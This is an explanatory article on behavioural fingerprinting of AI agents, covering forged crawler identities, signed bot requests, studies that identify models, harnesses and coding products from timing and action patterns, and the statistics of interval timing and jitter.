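# Behavioural fingerprinting of AI agents: timing, request order and retries as evidence of common control

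## Agents, declared identities and observable behaviour

Behavioural fingerprinting is recognising the source of online activity from patterns such as the timing and order of actions, the response to errors and the frequency of visits. Researchers and security companies now apply it to AI agents, systems in which a language model (a program such as GPT or Claude that generates text) chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. An agent can book a flight, compare prices or work through a mailbox with little supervision. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task and configuration. One operator can run many agents under many names.

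The administrator of an online shop might notice two accounts that behave alike despite having different names, network addresses and browsers. Both open the newest listings first, pause for about seven seconds between clicks, and come back every thirty minutes. When a page fails to load, both wait two, then four, then eight seconds before trying again. One operator may run both accounts, or two strangers may have downloaded the same free software and kept its default settings. The shop may also have so many visitors that two of them behave alike by chance. Behavioural fingerprinting is difficult mainly because the log could be identical in all three cases.

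### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. It receives the current state of its environment, the model chooses an action, software executes it, and after a wait the loop repeats from the new state. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes the usual parts of a web-browsing agent: a model for reasoning and planning, a set of tools, and a system prompt containing the model's standing instructions. Some agents receive the page as a parsed tree of its elements, some as annotated screenshots, and others as both. The model outputs a tool call, such as a click on a particular button, and a browser automation library such as Playwright performs it. The harness is the software around the model that passes it the page or data, executes its actions, and sets waits and retries.

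So several things shape what an observer records, and some of them have nothing to do with the agent.

| Source | Contribution to the recorded behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model | Which link or button comes next, how many steps a task takes, part of the delay before each action |
| Harness | The form in which the page reaches the model, typing by paste or key by key, fixed pauses, retry rules |
| Prompt | The task, any prescribed order of work, instructions such as "check every hour" |
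| Host machine | Processing speed, network distance, slowdowns from other programs |
| Site | Page layout, loading times, errors, limits on the rate of requests |
| Operator | The choice of model, harness, prompt and host; the schedule and the number of agents |

A seven-second pause may include a page load, a screenshot, a few seconds of text generation and a fixed delay set years ago in a configuration file. An outside observer sees only the total. The shop's administrator would most like to find the operator, but the operator affects the agent's behaviour mainly through the factors in the other rows of the table. An operator who keeps every default setting adds very little of their own to that behaviour.

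### Surface identity

An agent's surface identity is whatever it shows or declares about itself, including its account, network address, browser details and stated name. The name usually appears in the user-agent string, a line of text that a program sends with each web request and that the program's developer can set to anything. Chrome's string contains "Chrome", and the string of Anthropic's web crawler contains "ClaudeBot".

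Many attackers give their bots the names of AI agents. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports figures from the security company Cequence for one week of October 2026, when an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors, because attackers were trying stolen passwords in bulk. There were about one and a half times as many of these fake visits as genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. Infosecurity Magazine reports that between 16 May and 15 November, Cequence blocked 37,917 visits in which bots used AI agents' names while probing for configuration files, keys and admin consoles. The rate rose from fewer than 30 a day in May to a peak of around 1,450 a day in mid-October.

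Such probes made up 63% of visits under the names of agents from Perplexity, an AI search company. Cequence cautioned that any bot can use these names, so the figure does not implicate Perplexity. DataDome, a competing security company, found that nearly 2.4% of requests under the name PerplexityBot were fraudulent, the highest rate among the agents it tracked, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The gap is less surprising given that Cequence counted visits and DataDome counted requests, under different sets of names and at different customers' sites. Neither figure measures the general rate of forgery.

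GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, found scanners whose forged ClaudeBot user-agent string exactly matched Anthropic's. In late July and August 2026, the same 824 addresses sent requests under six AI crawler names, all with the same pattern in how the client software composed them. Over 90 days, that pattern appeared with more than 1,500 different user-agent strings. One of the six names was Google-Extended, which exists only for publishers to use in their rules for crawlers. No Google crawler sends it, so all 263,849 sessions under that name were forged.

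AI companies publish the address ranges of their crawlers, so a crawler's claimed identity is simple to check. None of the 824 addresses fell inside those ranges. The content-delivery company Fastly runs this check on its customers' traffic, and its *AI Bot Cosplay* reports that most AI bot traffic on Fastly's network is genuine. On 23 September 2026, though, about 6.3 million requests for private files failed the check, and most came from one campaign that rotated through a dozen AI bot names.

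The check catches people who falsely use a known name, but not agents that look like ordinary visitors. After a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, Cequence saw a new stream of traffic at a telecom carrier grow from roughly 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agents presented themselves as a normal desktop browser while they signed in, completed multi-factor authentication and reviewed bills, but the timing of a browser update revealed that they were automated.

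This need not involve deceit. Many agents drive a browser built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, so their user-agent strings are generic, as Wang and colleagues point out. Some agents run on the user's own computer and connect from a home address. Others connect from data centres. In a sample of traffic from Muse, Meta's personal agent, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, according to DataDome figures in Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Neither kind of address reliably shows whether a visitor is an agent or a person. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found that most do not disclose by default that they are AI. It did not test the agents, so actual practice may differ.

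Zohaib Ahmed, head of Resemble AI, distinguishes three kinds of agent in Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*. Declared agents identify themselves, undeclared agents don't but leave the usual marks of automation software, and disguised agents have an altered identity or browser fingerprint that makes them resemble regular visitors. Ahmed has a commercial interest in detection, and his claim that disguised agents are nearly impossible to catch with traditional tools is partly a sales argument. The distinction is still useful because it doesn't depend on that claim.

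### Signed requests

Cryptographic signatures offer a stronger form of declaration. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the protocol behind Web Bot Auth, a scheme for authenticating bots. An agent's provider creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a web address. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and includes the web address in a header. The site fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the site can log, limit or block requests by that web address, as it now does by network address and user-agent string. The provider can replace its keys and still be recognised, because its identifier is the address where the keys are published.

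A valid signature proves only that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major state explicitly that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The covered parts may include little more than the name of the destination site and the key's web address, in which case anyone who captures a request can reuse its signature at the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. An operator can also abandon one web address and set up another. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity too, so the signature does not establish that a language model takes part.

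Under the protocol, the private key belongs to the service provider. If the two shop accounts both send valid signatures that lead to the same provider, the administrator learns that both use that provider's agent, possibly along with a million other customers. The administrator still doesn't know whether the same person is behind both accounts.

An administrator knows even less about a request that has no signature. Most web requests are unsigned, and a site that receives one has "learned nothing about the sender", as Meunier and Major put it. People and programs, including programs with something to hide, can all omit the signature. The protocol is also new, and on 1 September 2026 Meunier and Major's text was still a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Some companies already build on the idea. Help Net Security's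 *Fingerprint enables enterprises to tell trusted AI agents apart from bots* reports that the security company Fingerprint promises to detect authorised agents from OpenAI, Manus and others "with 100% certainty". Even if the company keeps that promise, it covers only agents whose providers take part.

### Traces and the people who can record them

Behaviour offers evidence that does not depend on a declaration. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, define the record of a session, which they call a trace, as

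$$\tau = \{(s_t, u_t, \Delta t_t)\}_{t=1}^{T}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ (in their set-up, a screenshot of the page), $u_t$ is the action, $\Delta t_t$ is the time since the last action, and $T$ is the number of steps. For one of the shop accounts, part of the trace might be: list of new products, click on the first item, 7.2 seconds; product page, scroll down, 6.9 seconds; product page, click "back", 7.1 seconds. From these sequences Lugoloobi and colleagues compute features such as statistics of the intervals, the frequency of clicks, the moves between pages and the mix of action types. A behavioural fingerprint is a set of such measurements that helps to recognise the source. It doesn't include network addresses or request headers, so changing the address or browser name doesn't change the fingerprint.

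How much of an agent's behaviour an observer can record depends on where the observer collects the data. A website operator can use a script in the page, which can log clicks, scrolls and keystrokes to the millisecond, and the server's log, which holds only requests, their times and the responses. However, the script may never run when requests go to mobile endpoints, server-side services or an API (an interface through which programs exchange data without displaying a page), according to DataDome's findings in Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026).

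A network observer, such as an internet provider or a company's gateway, sits between the agent and the site. Encryption hides the pages and clicks from this observer, but not the size and timing of the packets. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite earlier work in which Zhang and colleagues used such metadata to infer which agent application was running.

Platforms that host accounts, such as mail services and workplace software, can compare activity across all those accounts, and they also keep records of sign-ins and permissions. Ahmed advises companies looking for unreported agents to start with the logs of employees granting outside applications access to their accounts. The agents use the employees' credentials, so in most other logs each agent looks like a very busy person. Activity too fast for a person, such as reading 400 emails in two minutes at three in the morning, can still reveal an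 agent.

The model provider sees an agent's instructions more directly than any website does. When an agent calls a hosted model, the provider receives the prompt and the screenshots or page text, produces the tool calls, and knows which customer account pays. But the provider does not see the waits and retries that the harness handles without the model. There may also be no provider at all, because attackers also run models on their own machines, according to research by the security company Thales summarised in Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026).

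### Three questions

The administrator's puzzle contains three separate questions. Is this visitor automated? Which software or model produced the behaviour? Who controls it?

Answering one of these questions can leave the next one open. GreyNoise showed that the forged crawlers it studied shared client software, but it noted that the shared pattern identifies the software and not the machine running it, and it named nobody as responsible. Lugoloobi and colleagues assume the agent is automated and ask only which model drives it. The question about software also has several levels. Wang and colleagues distinguish whole products, each with its own harness, while Lugoloobi and colleagues compare models within a shared harness.

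A case from Cequence shows how easily the first question can be confused with the third. Over 31 days the company blocked 3.51 million login requests at a consumer technology brand. About 82% of that traffic scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection and could be identified as automated only by its behaviour. Cequence calls the episode a coordinated attack, but it also says the requests came from home automation platforms, connectors for AI assistants and developers' custom tools, with real end users behind them. If that is right, "coordinated" is wrong or at least unproven, because shared software may explain why many people's assistants behaved alike. Common control would mean that one party could direct several of those agents, which machine-speed logins from thousands of addresses do not establish.

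### Known sources, unknown sources and macro F1

Most experiments address the second question, and their results need some explanation. In closed-set identification, the experimenter assumes that every trace comes from a list of known sources, and a classifier picks one of them. Suppose the shop has 100 labelled traces: 80 from agent X, 10 from agent Y and 10 from agent Z. The classifier labels every X and Y trace correctly but labels every Z trace as Y. Its accuracy is 90%, even though it identifies none of Z's traces.

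The F1 score is harder to flatter. For each class it combines precision $P$, the share of traces with a given label that deserve it, and recall $R$, the share of the class's traces that receive the label:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

X has an F1 of 1. Y has a recall of 1, but only 10 of the 20 traces classified as Y belong to it, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Z has an F1 of 0. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the three scores, 0.56, so Z counts as much as X even though X is eight times as common.

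Suppose a fourth agent, W, visits the shop. The closed-set classifier must assign W one of its three existing labels, while open-set identification adds the label "unknown". Lugoloobi and colleagues test open-set identification by leaving one agent at a time out of the training data and measuring how well the classifier separates that agent's traces from those of the known agents. They report this as AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen trace from the left-out agent as less familiar than a randomly chosen trace from a known agent. Guessing gives 0.5.

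Harnesses on the web are an open set, since anyone can write a new one at any time. If the shop's two accounts ran on different programs, neither on the list, a closed-set classifier might well label both X, and the administrator would mistake the shared label for evidence that the accounts are linked.

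## What experiments can identify from behaviour

A classifier can return only the labels its makers gave it, and researchers have labelled different things. Suppose Browser Use, an open-source harness, carries out a shopping task with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as its model. Wang and colleagues classify products, so they would label the session "Browser Use". *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares agent frameworks, so its label would be the same. Lugoloobi and colleagues would label the session "GPT-5.4". Both labels would be correct, but neither would identify the person who started the session.

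Each of these teams ran its own agents, so every agent session within a study has the same operator. A high score therefore shows that one operator's agents can behave very differently when they run on different software, but it doesn't show that a classifier could identify the operator.

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) used pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that coding agents wrote for public projects, rather than laboratory records. Its labels are coding products such as OpenAI Codex.

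| Study | A label stands for | Data | Same for every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | A model | 14 models, 1,050 tasks each | Harness, browser settings, tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | A product | 7 products, about 1,000 sessions each; 56 people | Website, tasks |
| Kang and colleagues | A framework or product | 6 agents, 30 runs each; 30 people | Website, prompt |
| Ghaleb | A coding product | 33,580 pull requests from 5 products | Nothing |

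### Telling models apart within one harness

Lugoloobi and colleagues connected 14 models to the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model only screenshots, and kept the settings identical. The models ranged from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to small ones that anyone can download and run. Each model attempted each task once, in a fresh browser, with a five-minute limit. In 600 tasks, drawn from the test collections 2WikiMultiHopQA and FRAMES, the model had to answer a question using Wikipedia. In the other 450, drawn from WebShop and DeepShop, it had to find a product on Amazon.

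The researchers computed 41 numbers for each session from the log of a script in the page. These included statistics on the intervals between events, the spread of click positions across the screen, scroll depth, the share of clicks that landed on links, and the share of key presses that were keys like Enter rather than letters. They then trained several kinds of classifier on half the tasks in each collection and tested them on a quarter. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did best overall.

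The classifier's macro F1 was 0.79 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 0.75 on FRAMES, 0.74 on WebShop and 0.73 on DeepShop. Random guessing among the 14 models would give about 0.07. The headline figure of "up to 96%" is the F1 for a single model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 97% on FRAMES, and at the low end, GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 45% on WebShop. The macro averages are a better guide to how well a website could identify the model behind an arbitrary visit.

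Lugoloobi and colleagues also checked whether the classifier was only separating strong models from weak ones. They found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy on FRAMES and the classifier's F1 for identifying it there (r = 0.14), although 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions correctly, and the classifier identified it with an F1 of 0.69. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for operating screens, answered 3% correctly and was identified with an F1 of 0.90. It finished only 10 of the 75 test questions, so the classifier may largely have recognised how it got stuck.

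Identification gets much harder as the number of candidate models grows. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, macro F1 was 0.968 with two models, 0.883 with six, 0.807 with ten and 0.779 with all 14. The decline on WebShop was slightly steeper, from 0.963 to 0.735. Scores were still falling at 14 models, and a public website may receive visits from far more. Studies that test different numbers of agents are also hard to compare, since a team that tests fewer will tend to report a higher score.

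The classifier also does poorly on short visits. Given only the first 10 events of a session, it had an average macro F1 of 0.27 over the four collections. This rose to 0.56 after 50 events and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete sessions. Each key press counts as an event, so ten events can amount to one typed word. The method can hardly identify a visitor that opens a page, clicks once and leaves. Training on under a third of the available traces was enough to approach the best scores, and fitting a new classifier took about three seconds.

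Lugoloobi and colleagues did not include human sessions or ordinary bots, so any errors in detecting the agents would add to those reported here.

### When the harness, task or site changes

These scores apply when the training and test sessions share a harness, a website and a type of task. Lugoloobi and colleagues changed each of these in turn, which shows what the fingerprint depends on.

| Difference between training and test sessions | Macro F1 | Macro F1 after training on both conditions | Guessing |
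|---|---|---|---|
| None (14 models) | 0.73–0.79 | – | 0.07 |
| Other task collection, same site | 0.41–0.56 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.07 |
| Other site | 0.26–0.30 | – | 0.07 |
| None (6 models) | 0.80–0.83 | – | 0.167 |
| Other harness (6 models) | 0.099–0.214 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.167 |

The harness test reran six of the models in Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as screenshots. A classifier trained to recognise GPT-5.4 in Midscene.js was about as accurate as guessing when GPT-5.4 ran in Browser Use. This suggests that the fingerprint depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness determines which actions are available and how a decision such as "search for running shoes" becomes a series of recorded events, so the same decision can leave quite different traces in different harnesses.

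The models still differed from one another in Browser Use. A classifier trained on examples from both harnesses recognised them nearly as well as one that specialised in either. In effect, it learned two sets of patterns for each model, and it needed labelled examples of both. The classifier therefore recognises a pairing of model and harness, as Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude. An operator who moves to another harness no longer matches the old fingerprint, and a website can't recognise the new one until it has collected traces of the new pairing. The experiment covers only two harnesses, which differ both in what they show the model and in how they carry out its actions, so it doesn't show which difference made recognition worse. Replacing the software that serves the model reduced recognition far less.

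The drop between task collections is more surprising, because 2WikiMultiHopQA and FRAMES both require an agent to gather facts from several Wikipedia pages, and neither the harness nor the site changed. A classifier trained on one collection and tested on the other scored 0.41 in one direction and 0.50 in the other. Some of the 41 numbers, such as the number of pages visited and the length of the session, depend on the question. The scores are also averages, and results varied widely between models. Seed-2.0-Lite remained easy to recognise, with F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.91. Qwen3.5-27B's scores fell from 0.91 and 0.97 within the two collections to 0.02 and 0.01 across them. So large a drop may mean that the classifier had learned some condition of the runs, such as server load, rather than how the model browses.

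A website can overcome the problem by collecting traces from a variety of tasks on its own pages. Training on both Wikipedia collections brought the scores back to 0.81 and 0.77, and training on both Amazon collections gave 0.79 and 0.71. Traces from another website are much less useful. A classifier trained on Wikipedia scored 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia. These scores are about four times better than guessing, so a little of the fingerprint carries over between sites, but far too little to identify a model with confidence. Random delays and a standardised prompt, like the change of harness, lowered the scores of a classifier that had not been trained on them, and retraining recovered most of the loss.

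All these tests are closed-set, meaning that the classifier was trained on every model it had to identify. In the open-set test, which left a model out of training, the classifier could only sometimes tell that the traces came from an unfamiliar model. AUROC exceeded 0.60 for most models, against 0.5 for guessing. The highest score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Seed-2.0-Lite, which was easy to identify in the closed-set tests, scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four collections. On those three, the classifier tended to mistake it for a model from the training set, rating its traces as more familiar than those of models it had been trained on. A website would often face this problem because companies release new models frequently.

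### Telling products apart

Wang and colleagues tested seven AI agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and its Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. They built a website and gave every visitor a private copy at a random address, so they always knew which agent had produced which session. The agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and wrote a forum post. The students contributed 546 sessions on their own computers.

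The researchers extracted 418 browser details, such as screen size and installed fonts, and 50 behavioural features from each session. A classifier using only the browser details achieved an F1 of about 0.80. It couldn't tell Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome apart when they ran on the same Mac, because their browser details were identical. Using only the behavioural features gave an F1 of 0.999, whether or not the classes included the students.

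Each product comes with its own harness, and harnesses enter text into text boxes in many different ways.

| Product | Entering text | Scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | Long bursts |
| Atlas | Triggers a paste event from code | Short bursts |
| Comet | Triggers a paste event; on Windows, first selects the whole field | Short bursts |
| Claude for Chrome | Sets the field's value directly | Short bursts |
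| Browser Use | Clears the field, then types | Jumps and short bursts |
| Skyvern | Inserts long text directly, except for the last 20 characters, which it types | Jumps straight to an element |
| Manus | Presses delete, then types | Jumps straight to an element |

Some of these habits are odd enough to notice without a classifier. ChatGPT Agent uses Ctrl+V even when its browser reports that it is running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Browser Use triggered about twice as many "change" events as the other agents on the flight form, because it clears each field before filling it in. Skyvern repeatedly typed an answer, deleted it and typed an equivalent one. Wang and colleagues suggest it may have been trying several versions generated by its model.

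The prompt can change a habit. The forum task told the agents to type rather than paste, and only Claude for Chrome switched its method. The other habits in the table probably come more from the harness. Wang and colleagues could check this in the source code of Browser Use and Skyvern, where they found the instruction to clear the field and the rule about the last 20 characters.

With all seven products, the mouse pointer jumped straight to the next target, whereas the students' pointers left a continuous path between clicks. This made people very easy to recognise, but the difference doesn't hold for all agents. Kang and colleagues recorded pointer movement between clicks from agents by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that operate a computer through screenshots.

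The near-perfect score also depended on familiar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the behavioural F1 fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. Observing an agent fill in short fields does not show how it would write a long post. Adding the browser details raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.97, but this may partly reflect the laboratory setup. The five products that run on a user's computer all ran on the same few machines, and for most of them the number of distinct browser fingerprints closely matched the number of machines. To some extent, the classifier could therefore recognise the researchers' computers, which would not help identify agents running on other computers.

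The classifier is closed-set, meaning it can only choose among the agents it was trained on. Its score from behaviour alone kept improving for about three minutes of observation, roughly as long as most agents needed for an entire task. With browser details included, the score levelled off after about one minute.

Wang and colleagues also compared their system, FP-Agent, with the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. With both of its settings against AI bots switched on, Cloudflare blocked Manus, but the other six agents completed their tasks. FP-Agent recognised all seven. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because Manus had identified itself.

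The comparison is a little unfair to Cloudflare because FP-Agent had been trained on the same seven agents on the same website, while Cloudflare's controls have to work on millions of sites without shutting out customers. The comparison also leaves out Cloudflare's paid services. Still, it shows that an administrator who turns on the free settings shouldn't expect them to stop an agent that looks like an ordinary visitor.

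### A perfect score on a single task

Kang and colleagues reached 100% in a test of three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) and three agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that came with their own models. All three frameworks used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, whereas Lugoloobi and colleagues kept the harness and changed the model. The frameworks were still easy to tell apart, so the software around a model is enough to produce a fingerprint. For the three company agents, the model and the software changed together, so these data do not show which of them mattered.

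The test website had seven pages with small traps. Two looked like the same sign-up form, but the button worked on only one of them. On another, a button appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel. A quiz had buttons whose internal names contradicted the visible answers. Each agent visited the pages 30 times with the same prompt, which was to take them in a fixed order, do one short task on each and move on. Thirty people did the same.

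The researchers computed 108 behavioural features for each run. They held back one run per class, trained a classifier on the other 29, and repeated this until they had tested every run. The classifier made no mistakes with behavioural features. Its accuracy fell to 77% with features of the encrypted connection and 82% with features of the request headers, partly because some rival products looked almost identical at that level.

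There were 210 runs by agents and people. Even if they were all independent, a perfect result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%. A more serious limitation is that each test run repeated something the classifier had already seen 29 times, with an identical prompt and the same pages in the same order. Some of the features record which pages the agent visited and how its events were distributed among them. For example, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared on hovering, and several agents skipped the last page. These differences are excellent clues to an agent's identity, but they are specific to this website.

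Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on a new task or on later versions of the agents. The fall from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80 in Wang and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what might happen on a new task, though the features and agents were different. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier's performance may decline as products change. For example, an update that makes an agent type where it used to paste could erase a distinctive habit. Their 100% result applies to recognising one more repetition of a known task by a known version of a known agent, so an administrator watching unfamiliar agents do whatever their users ask should expect a considerably lower figure.

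Performance was much lower early in a visit, even on this website. After three requests, all the features together gave a macro F1 of just over 0.6, mostly from the connection and header details, because the agent had not yet done enough for its behaviour to be useful.

Kang and colleagues mention another limit that matters more for linking accounts. If two agents have identical software and make decisions in the same way, their framework will treat them as one system.

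### Coding agents on GitHub

Coding agents leave a written record in pull requests, which contain a title, a description, the changed code and commit messages (short notes on each step). Ghaleb analysed 33,580 pull requests from OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, using a classifier to identify which agent had produced each one. The classifier used 41 features, including the length and format of the messages, how changes were spread across files, and the time of submission.

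The classifier achieved an F1 of 97.2%, but that average weights each product by its number of pull requests, and 65% of them came from Codex. The unweighted average across the five products is about 89%. Claude Code, with 458 pull requests, had an F1 of 67%, and the classifier missed 43% of them.

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) re-examined the same pull requests a few months later. It is not an independent replication, but it corrects the earlier study. Coding agents often add a line such as "Generated with Claude Code" to their messages, which identifies the product and also turns a one-line message into a longer one. The earlier study had counted the multi-line format as a writing habit. After Ghaleb removed the added lines, the share of commit messages with more than one line fell from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot.

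The earlier study was also wrong to describe detailed messages of several lines as the hallmark of Codex, which writes very short ones, with a median of 35 characters. Message format was important to the classifier because Codex scored low on it, but the measure of importance didn't show whether a high or a low score pointed to Codex.

The new classifier still had a weighted F1 of 0.96 and a macro F1 of 0.84 after the giveaway lines were removed. Most of the information was in how the agents described their work. On a sample with more equal numbers from each product, the descriptions and commit messages alone gave a weighted F1 of 0.89, and the code alone gave 0.59. The fingerprint was also more reliable under new conditions than those of the browser agents. Using text alone, macro F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.74 on projects absent from the training data, and to 0.75 on pull requests from a later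 period. Scores were lower for unfamiliar programming languages, between 0.43 and 0.71. For products left out of the training data, Ghaleb reports an AUROC of 0.84, as good as the best that Lugoloobi and colleagues obtained for any model.

The dataset identifies Claude Code's pull requests by a line that the agent adds to them. Claude Code's F1 was 0.72 with that line and the other giveaways left in, and 0.45 with them removed. Only the lower figure is evidence about its style. The dataset also mislabels some pull requests as human, because at least 5% of those it attributes to humans disclose help from an AI agent.

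The results on unfamiliar projects are the most relevant to who controls an agent. The classifier can recognise Codex in projects that were not in its training data because Codex writes the same terse messages in every project. A match in this style is therefore evidence of which product was used, not of who was using it.

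## Timing and jitter

The two accounts at the shop both pause for about seven seconds between clicks. This match is weaker evidence of common control if many unrelated agents pause for about as long. How common such pauses are depends on what happens during them.

### What fills an interval

The inter-event interval is the time between two consecutive recorded actions. For an agent, it usually covers one turn of the agent loop. The harness may wait for a fixed time so that the page can finish changing, and a developer may have added a random pause. If the steps follow one another, the interval is their sum:

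$$\Delta = L + N + M + H + J$$

Here $L$ is page loading, $N$ is network delay, $M$ is model inference (the time the model takes to process its input and generate its output), $H$ is the harness's fixed waits and $J$ is any deliberate random pause.

Inference time depends on how much the model writes as well as on the hardware. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At 25 milliseconds per token, a 40-token command to click a button takes one second, and the same command after 400 tokens of reasoning takes eleven. The input also grows during a session as the history of earlier steps accumulates, and longer inputs take longer to process. Lugoloobi and colleagues try to capture this slowdown with a feature that divides the average interval in the second half of a session by the average in the first half.

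Network delay lengthens the interval between requests when the agent has to wait for the site's response. If the agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the agent also waits while the screenshot travels there and the answer travels back. A constant delay on the way to the site doesn't change the intervals in the server's log, because it makes every timestamp late by the same amount.

These invented figures show how a seven-second interval might arise:

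| Part | Mean (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Page loading | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Network delay | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model inference | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Harness wait | 2.0 | 0 |
| Whole interval | 7.0 | 0.99 |

The average interval is the sum of the averages of its parts. Standard deviations, which measure how much each part varies, can't be added this way. If the parts vary independently, though, the squares of their standard deviations (the variances) can be, giving 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.98. The standard deviation of the whole interval is the square root of that, 0.99. Inference makes up about half of the average interval but more than four-fifths of the variance. The harness wait is always two seconds, so it adds nothing to the variance.

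### Summarising many intervals

For $n$ intervals, the mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation are

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\Delta_i-\bar{\Delta})^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CV} = \frac{s}{\bar{\Delta}}$$

The coefficient of variation expresses the spread as a fraction of the mean. It has no unit, so an analyst can compare an agent that acts every seven seconds with one that acts every hour. In the example it is 0.14. Without the harness wait, the standard deviation would still be 0.99 seconds, but the mean would fall to 5.0 seconds and the coefficient would rise to 0.20. A fixed wait therefore makes an agent look more regular, although its other steps vary as much as before. If the developer kept the fixed wait and added a random pause of between zero and five seconds, the mean would rise to 9.5 seconds, the standard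 deviation to 1.75 seconds and the coefficient to 0.18.

The mean and standard deviation are sensitive to rare long delays. If nine intervals last seven seconds and one lasts a minute because a page hangs, the mean is 12.3 seconds and the standard deviation is 15.9 seconds. Percentiles are steadier. The 10th percentile, for example, is the value below which a tenth of the intervals fall. The 50th percentile, or median, is still seven seconds in this example. A fixed wait raises every percentile by the same amount, while slow pages and long bouts of reasoning mostly raise the upper ones.

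An average over all events can also mislead, because it mixes time spent deciding with time spent typing. If an agent pauses for seven seconds and then types "running shoes" with 20 milliseconds between keys, its 13 intervals have a mean of 0.56 seconds. An agent that pauses for just as long but pastes the words has a single interval of seven seconds. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore also measure the intervals between clicks, between page changes and between key presses separately. Fifteen of their 41 features describe time.

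### Jitter and sample size

Jitter is random variation in the time between actions, whether a developer adds it or the system causes it. Suppose an agent waits 30 seconds between actions, with jitter of up to 20% either way, so that its waits are uniformly distributed between 24 and 36 seconds. The standard deviation is the width of that range divided by $\sqrt{12}$, or $12/\sqrt{12} = 3.46$ seconds, and the coefficient of variation is $3.46/30 = 0.115$.

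Exponential waits are far more irregular. They arise when an event is equally likely to happen at any moment, however long ago the last one was. Their standard deviation equals their mean, so their coefficient of variation is always 1.

| Waits with a mean of 30 seconds | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% either way | 25.2 | 30.0 | 34.8 | 3.46 | 0.115 |
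| Exponential | 3.2 | 20.8 | 69.1 | 30.0 | 1 |

A coefficient near 0.1 suggests a timer or some other steady process, but it doesn't show that anyone added jitter on purpose. The seven-second example had a coefficient of 0.14 with no deliberate randomness.

How well could an administrator distinguish this agent from another whose base wait is 31 seconds, also with 20% jitter? The second agent's standard deviation is 3.58 seconds. A standard way to compare the two averages is to divide their difference by its standard error, the amount by which chance typically shifts it. With $n$ intervals from each agent, the expected result is

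$$z = \frac{31-30}{\sqrt{3.46^2/n + 3.58^2/n}}$$

This gives a $z$ of about 2 for 100 intervals and about 4 for 400. Two agents with identical settings would differ by at least 2 standard errors in about one comparison in 20, and by at least 4 in about six in 100,000. So 100 intervals barely separate the two agents, while 400 do so clearly. The $z$ of 2 for 100 intervals is an average, so a single comparison might give 1 or 3, and about half would fall short of the usual threshold of 1.96. At 30 seconds each, 400 intervals take three hours and 20 minutes to collect.

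The calculation assumes that the intervals are independent, but a busy server can slow down several pages in a row. If neighbouring intervals have a correlation of 0.3 that fades steadily with distance, 400 intervals carry only as much information about the mean as 215 independent ones, and $z$ falls to about 2.9.

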